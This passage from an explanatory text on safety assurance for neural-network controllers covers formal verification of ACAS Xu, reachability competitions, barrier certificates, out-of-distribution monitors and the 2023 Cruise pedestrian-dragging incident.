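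2. If the bounds satisfy the property, stop, because the property holds on this set.
3. Otherwise, search the set for an input that violates the property. Finding one settles the question too.
4. If the search finds nothing, split the set and repeat the procedure on each part.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The first unit is therefore at most x/2 and the second at most 1 − x/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without any split.

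Verification programs can also split the problem into cases based on the hidden units. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the case is fixed for every unit, only linear formulas remain, which are easy to check. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Good bounds often rule out most combinations early, so verification usually takes far less computation than that.

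### Checking the advice of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This version had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. The five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chose the advisory with the lowest score.

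Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. Their values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and the program corrects them one pair at a time. It splits on a unit, considering its active and inactive cases separately, only after correcting that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

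They checked ten properties, most of them on one network and the rest on 36 to 45:

| Property | Networks where it held | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
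| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties, one network each) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The 35 violations of the second were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. A violation can therefore result from a badly chosen property rather than a dangerous network.

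Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed. They monitored the accumulated rounding error but could not guarantee that it never affected a result.

### Collisions that the properties did not exclude

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly. They worked backwards from collisions:

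1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one.
2. Divide all collision states into small sets. A collision here means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same height.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the ones where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
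5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range.
6. If a path goes back that far, replay it forwards without rounding.

The search found collisions in the original, unrounded system, usually in less than a minute. In one, the protected aircraft flew so slowly that it could not get out of the way, although the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the collision.

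A property of a single output does not determine where the aircraft will be a minute later. Similarly, suppose an engineer proves that the cart's policy never accelerates towards the wall when the margin b is below 2 metres. A policy that always coasts satisfies this property at every step, but the cart still hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system was safe for protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This doesn't prove that the original system is safe, but a designer could keep the rounding in the aircraft's software, though performance would be slightly worse. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

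They also ran random simulations for comparison. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 collisions on average. When the height difference changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million had none. In 150 million same-height simulations, no collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

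### Following sets of states forwards

Closed-loop reachability usually works in the other direction, from a set of starting states:

1. Calculate a set that contains every action the network could choose from these states.
2. Calculate a set that contains every state the machine could reach before the next decision.
3. Repeat from this new set until the end of the run.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set will reach one within that time. This calculation checks the actions a particular policy will take, whereas a safety filter based on reachability looks for a safe action.

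The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the program encloses each one in a simpler, larger shape. Each step starts from the previous step's larger shape, so the excess can accumulate.

Suppose a network has learned the speed rule u = 5·(v_target − v), which halves the cart's speed error at every step. If the error starts between −0.1 and +0.1 m/s, u lies between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s² and can change the speed by up to 0.05 m/s in one step. Plain interval arithmetic treats the error and the action as independent, so it ignores the fact that the action always reduces the error. It adds 0.05 m/s to 0.1 m/s and gives a limit of 0.15 m/s after one step. After five steps, the calculated limit is 0.76 m/s, but the real error is at most about 0.003 m/s.

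Better programs describe the actions as functions of the state, which preserves much of the connection between the two. They also divide the set of starting states into smaller pieces. Both techniques take more computing time.

The ARCH workshop's yearly competition shows how far these methods reach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results of four programs on 12 systems with neural-network controllers. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. These four systems show the range of difficulty:

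| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone rising to a set height | 12 | 5 s | One program proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One program proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide as required |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | No program proved it for the full starting set |

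On the drone, a third program succeeded only after its team made the starting ranges 100 times narrower. The balancing controller has four state variables, but it acts 50 times a second, so a proof covering ten seconds needs 500 rounds of enclosure. Reducing four starting ranges to 40% of their width leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

The spacecraft's controller, trained by reinforcement learning, must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the other craft. Simulations suggest that it does, but one program failed to prove this because the set of possible states it calculated grew too large to be useful. Another program proved it for half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. They also reused the 12 systems from 2025. The programs solved almost the same problems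 as before, although one was much faster on several.

How a policy is trained can make it easier to verify. For a simulated robot that drives round an obstacle, one program took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

### Certificates that cover all later times

A reachability proof covers only a fixed period, such as five seconds. A control barrier function, b, can remove this time limit. If an engineer proves that the policy's action in every state with b ≥ 0 leads to another state with b ≥ 0, the set of these states is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays there under that policy. The verifier checks only one step, but it must do so for every state in the set.

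A Lyapunov function does something similar for stability. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define it as a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the controlled machine moves. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction is an example. A machine that starts with V below some value c can never reach a state where V is above c. If V also decreases at every state except the target, the machine settles at the target.

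Such functions are hard to find by hand for complicated machines, so researchers train a second network to serve as one. A trained barrier function h is only a guess until someone checks it:

1. Combine the policy, the model of the machine and h into one formula.
2. Search for a state with h ≥ 0 that breaks a constraint, or from which the policy's action leads to h < 0.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data, retrain the networks and search again.
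4. If a verifier proves that no such state exists, the machine stays safe from every state with h ≥ 0, provided the model is correct.

The proof checks the finished function h, so it doesn't matter how h was produced. But training may never produce a function that passes.

The proof is more likely to succeed if the designer leaves some margin. With the cart's largest safe set, b ≥ 0, the policy must brake at exactly 5 m/s² everywhere on the set's edge, and a network that outputs 4.99 fails the check. With h = d − v²/8, braking at 4 m/s² is enough, so small errors in the network don't invalidate the proof. As with a robust filter, the margin lowers the speed limit.

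### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. For a ReLU network, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change is a valid L. In the network with two hidden units, each layer stretches a change by at most √2, so the product is 2, but the smallest valid L is 1 because the output never changes by more than the input does. In deep networks, the product can be far too large to be useful.

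With a good value of L, a test at one point also covers nearby points. Suppose the cart must brake at 4 m/s² or harder at a certain distance, and the policy's acceleration changes by at most 10 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. If the policy brakes at 4.8 m/s² at one tested speed, it brakes at 4 m/s² or harder at every speed within 0.08 m/s of it. About 63 such tests can cover a range of 10 m/s. With the same spacing, two inputs need about 4,000 tests, and 12 inputs need about 4 × 10²¹.

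A small L also limits the effect of a sensor error. With the same policy, a speed reading that is wrong by 0.1 m/s changes the acceleration by at most 1 m/s². But a policy with a small L can't react sharply. If its output may change by at most 2 m/s² per metre of distance, the change from full acceleration to full braking takes at least 5 metres at constant speed.

### Larger networks, smaller questions

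VNN-COMP is the main competition for verifying networks on their own. Its networks range from about 100 adjustable numbers to 138 million, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds with straight lines, as in the small example, and splits where necessary. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

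The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, and some of its verification tasks involve changes to a single pixel. A controller's certificate has to hold over a whole region of states, and the networks in the control tasks are much smaller. In one set of tasks, safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. A verifier that can handle slightly altered photographs on the largest network may therefore fail on a small controller that has to be safe across a whole region of states.

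Verification sometimes times out even on image networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed six such networks for the competition, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks with them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. About 5% timed out. On one set of images, a wide network timed out on 14.3% of tasks and a narrower one on 6.6%. The wide network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier could prove it correct on fewer images (60.3% against 66.0%).

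The verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Some tasks have known answers or deliberately hidden violations to expose faulty proofs. One entry, SobolBox, can report that a property holds when its search has found no violation, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues explain that rounding can also change the verdict when an output lies almost exactly on the limit. An engineer who relies on a proof needs to know which program produced it and whether that program allows for rounding.

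### What a proof leaves out

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the machine, and a small change in the model can reverse the result. In the ARCH competition, three programs used a model in which the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it brings a pendulum into its permitted range of angles in time. The fourth program used a model in which the controller acts continuously, and found a starting state from which the same controller fails.

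The model also includes any people in the control loop. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells pilots to climb or descend. For one starting climb rate, two programs proved that the aircraft avoid each other if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a near collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

Some benchmarks use another neural network to model the physics. For example, one set of stability tasks in VNN-COMP uses a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion. A proof of stability then applies to that network, and extending it to the real drone requires a bound on how much the two differ.

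Cameras are harder to model than distance sensors, because nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might produce. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the competition uses a generative network that produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only the images this network can generate, which may not include a real image taken with snow on the lens.

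Engineers can extend a proof to untested conditions by adding them to the set of conditions it covers. If they don't know how well the cart's brakes will grip, they can treat the braking limit as another variable, with any value between 3 and 5 m/s². A successful proof then covers every floor in that range, including those the cart has never driven on. The policy has to be cautious enough for the worst of these floors, and the extra variable makes verification slower. The proof no longer applies if oil reduces the limit to 2.5 m/s², or if a wheel seizes and the cart turns.

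## Can a controller tell that it has left its tested range?

Every test and proof covers a stated set of conditions, so operators need an alarm when the machine leaves that set. The policy doesn't provide one, so engineers add a separate check, which can compare measured conditions with a declared range, the policy's inputs with its training data, or the machine's motion with a prediction.

### Comparing conditions with a declared range

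A range check works as follows:

1. List the conditions that matter and give each one a permitted range.
2. Assign a sensor to each condition.
3. At every step, compare each reading with its range, after allowing for sensor error.
4. Raise an alarm if a reading is missing or outside its range.

For the cart, the list might be a load of up to 100 kg, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a floor between dry and damp. If the scale is accurate to within 2 kg, the alarm should sound at any reading above 98 kg, because the true load could be over 100 kg. Without a moisture sensor, the controller can't check the floor limit. Checking each range separately also allows combinations the policy wasn't trained on, such as the heaviest load on the dampest floor, unless the designer lowers the load limit on damp floors.

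SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the declared conditions in which a driving feature should work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. At Level 3, the system must prompt a person to take over when it is about to leave the domain. At Level 4, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop, without help. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing the domain. Neither standard specifies which conditions are safe for a particular car.

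The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the operational domain of a whole system and the operational design domain of its learned component. The cart's operational domain might be "indoor floors, dry or damp", while its policy's operational design domain might be "distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 10 m/s". The policy's domain leaves out the floor because the policy has no input for it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component.

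This distinction comes from Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal concerns systems that assist people or work with them, so it would not cover a policy that flies without human supervision.

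### Comparing inputs with the training data

Range checks are of little use for camera images, because every pixel of an unfamiliar image is still within its normal range. One alternative is to measure how much the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ. The training data push the networks towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built this idea into a safety filter for robots with cameras:

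1. Train a "world model", a network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after an action.
2. Train five or ten smaller networks, each from different random starting values, to make the same prediction. Each gives a best guess and a spread.
3. Measure their disagreement D on held-out familiar runs, and set a threshold that few of these runs exceed for more than a small share of their steps.
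4. Treat any predicted step with D above the threshold as a failure, like a collision. Use reachability to find the states from which the robot can't avoid failure.
5. While the robot runs, let the policy act if the predicted next state is safe. Otherwise, use a learned fallback.
6. If D is above the threshold for the fallback's action too, halt and ask a person for help.

The measure of disagreement has to separate ignorance from ordinary noise. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ and best guesses Δ apart, it reduces to

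D = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)))/2]

Suppose both networks predict the cart's speed with a spread of 0.1 m/s. D is 0.12 if their mean predictions differ by 0.1 m/s, and 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69, if they differ by 0.4 m/s. If both networks predict the same mean with a spread of 0.4 m/s, D is zero because their estimates of the noise also match.

The threshold limits false alarms in runs that resemble the training data, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, because the calibration data contain none.

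In one test, a simulated car had to avoid two strips of ground. None of its 1,000 training runs entered the strips. The table shows how well several filters detected the states from which the car could no longer avoid the strips.

| Check | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the calibrated threshold | 95% | 7% |
| The same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 43% | 2% |
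| The same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 96% | 15% |
| Rarity of the compressed state, ignoring the action | 56% | 1% |

The check in the last row did badly because a world model can predict a familiar-looking outcome for an unfamiliar situation. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the model predicted that a car entering an unknown danger zone would reappear somewhere safe.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with the full method. The full method overrode the policy about 38% of the time, and 8% of its runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 7% and 1% for the simpler filter. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, and the tower collapsed less often with the full method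 than with the simpler filter. They don't claim a guarantee for the whole system, because both the world model and the fallback are learned.

### Comparing motion with a prediction

An ensemble that receives only distances and speeds can't detect a wet floor, but the floor does change how the cart moves. A prediction residual is the difference between the measured motion and the motion that a model predicted:

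1. Record the measured state and the actions over the next few steps.
2. Use the model to predict how the state should change.
3. Measure the actual change and subtract the prediction.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than sensor noise can plausibly explain.

Suppose the cart can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, and its speed readings have a typical error of 0.1 m/s. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of 0.14 m/s. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, noise causes a false alarm in about one comparison in 2,500. After four steps of full braking, the cart should have lost 2 m/s but has lost only 1.2. The residual of 0.8 m/s triggers the alarm with about 98% probability.

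The cart travels 3.8 metres during these four steps, so the alarm may come too late. If the cart coasts, there is no residual, however slippery the floor is. The designer can have the cart test its brakes early. If it starts braking at 10 m/s, 25 metres from the wall, after four steps it is moving at 8.8 m/s with 21.2 metres left. It needs only 12.9 metres to stop on the wet floor.

Each check misses changes that another can catch:

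| Change | Range check | Ensemble disagreement | Prediction residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 150 kg load, weighed by a scale | Alarm | Possible alarm if the load is an input | Alarm if the load alters the motion enough |
| A wet floor, no moisture sensor | No alarm | No alarm if the inputs look normal | Alarm once the cart brakes |
| Snow on a camera lens | No alarm unless someone lists it | Possible alarm | Alarm only if it disturbs the measured motion |
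| A distance sensor that always reads 20 metres too long | Alarm only if a reading exceeds the track's length | No alarm if the readings look normal | No alarm, because the changes in distance are correct |

To catch the last fault, the cart needs a second distance sensor or a known landmark.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one minute in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. A detector catches 99% of these minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million minutes, it produces:

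| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar minutes | 99 | 1 |
| Familiar minutes | 9,999 | 989,901 |

About one in 100 alarms is real (99 of 10,098). Catching every unfamiliar minute would add one real alarm. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would make about half of the alarms real.

A designer could reach that rate by combining two such detectors and acting only if both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to one in 10,000 minutes of familiar conditions, while the detection rate would fall only to 98%. In practice, their errors may not be independent, because the same harmless change, such as a new poster on the wall, can trigger both.

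*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested a combination of this kind. Its method, FIPER, predicts a failure only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the actions its policy generates are unusually varied. FIPER still predicted 91% of failures, and it gave far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. That version gave earlier warnings and caught more failures, so the researchers suggest it for robots that could injure people or damage expensive objects.

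### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

A controller may correctly detect an unfamiliar condition that doesn't require a response. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose camera system fails to recognise objects. Missing a distant bird of an unknown species is less likely to cause a collision than missing a nearby tree. Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should estimate how an error will affect the whole machine, as well as whether an input is unusual.

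How long errors last also matters. A drone may tolerate missing an object in one image, but a vision system trained on daytime pictures may make the same mistakes throughout a night flight. Seo and colleagues' Jenga robot kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, because its networks' predictions still agreed. Larger visual changes made it halt.

Familiar conditions can also be dangerous. If training often included the cart's critical state at 12 metres and 10 m/s, no novelty detector would flag it. Stopping a wrong action there requires a safety filter or a Simplex monitor.

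### Detecting a failure directly

A monitor can instead learn to recognise a failing policy, but it needs examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier project that had to collect about 2,000 robot runs for this purpose. The paper's own method sets its alarm threshold without failure data and varies it during the task, because a score that is normal while a gripper closes may be a warning sign while the arm moves freely.

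Reported detection rates also depend on what researchers count as a detection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts an alarm at any moment of a failed run as a success for the detector, even if it comes long before anything goes wrong or after the robot has dropped the object. A high detection rate therefore means little without the time of the first alarm, which the paper reports separately.

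*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested monitors that read a policy's internal signals. One detected 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its median delay was 10 steps after the failure began. The monitor it was compared with detected 95% of failures, with 6% false alarms and a median delay of 25 steps.

With the better figures, about one alarm in four would be real if the policy failed in one run in 100, and about one in 31 if it failed in one run in 1,000. A delay of 10 steps may be acceptable for an arm that has lost its grip on a cup. The cart runs at ten steps a second, so the same delay would last one second, and at 10 m/s the cart would travel 10 metres in that time.

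Results on a physical robot were weaker, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one in about 84% of pairs (95% interval 64% to 100%). The robot data contained at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of another. To check whether this shortage explained the weaker results, the researchers gave the monitor equally small samples from a larger data set. They attribute the difference instead to how little of each failure was recorded, because the operator stopped failing attempts early and only about two seconds of each recording came after the failure began.

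### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Slowing the cart does little harm and often helps. If it slows from 10 to 6 m/s, its stopping distance on the wet floor falls from 16.7 to 6 metres. The designer can slow the cart at a sensitive threshold and reserve a full stop for stronger evidence. A fixed-wing aircraft has less room to slow down, because flying too slowly is dangerous.

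Switching to a backup controller helps if the unfamiliar condition affects the policy but not the backup. A backup that uses a laser sensor may work normally when the camera images are unfamiliar, but one that relies on dry-floor braking will fail along with the policy on a wet floor.

A person can recognise situations that no designer listed, but needs time. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to understand an alarm, a cart moving at 10 m/s covers 100 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or stop before the operator responds. False alarms also use up the operator's attention. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per minute, 1,000 hours of operation produce about 600 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to investigate, that is 50 hours of work, and an operator who finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may stop looking carefully.

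Stopping seems the safest choice for most ground vehicles, but its safety depends on where and how the machine stops. Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone making an emergency landing could come down on a busy road.

### A fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). California's Department of Motor Vehicles later took Cruise's driverless cars off public roads. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the attempt to pull over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

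Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision and to stay still after others. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software based its response on the location of the impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise said the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. None of the official findings describes the pullover as a learned behaviour.

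*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A range check would probably have given no warning, because the car was on a city street, below the speed limit, and the investigation mentions no environmental factor that contributed to the crash. The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. It was already moving by the time remote staff connected, so they had no chance to prevent the manoeuvre.

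A check on the car's motion did limit the harm, although it didn't identify the cause of the abnormal motion. The trapped pedestrian impeded the car's movement, and a wheel began to slip. About four seconds after the pullover began, the slip triggered a mode that slowed the car to a halt, which took another three seconds. Without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

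Koopman also points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk. In SAE J3016, the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the standard explicitly excludes safety from its scope. If a car has already stopped over an injured person, staying still is less risky than moving.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with its update, the car would have stayed still in this collision. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Staying still after every collision would cause other problems, since Cruise's cars had already obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman thinks that in this case the car should at least have waited for remote staff's approval before moving again.
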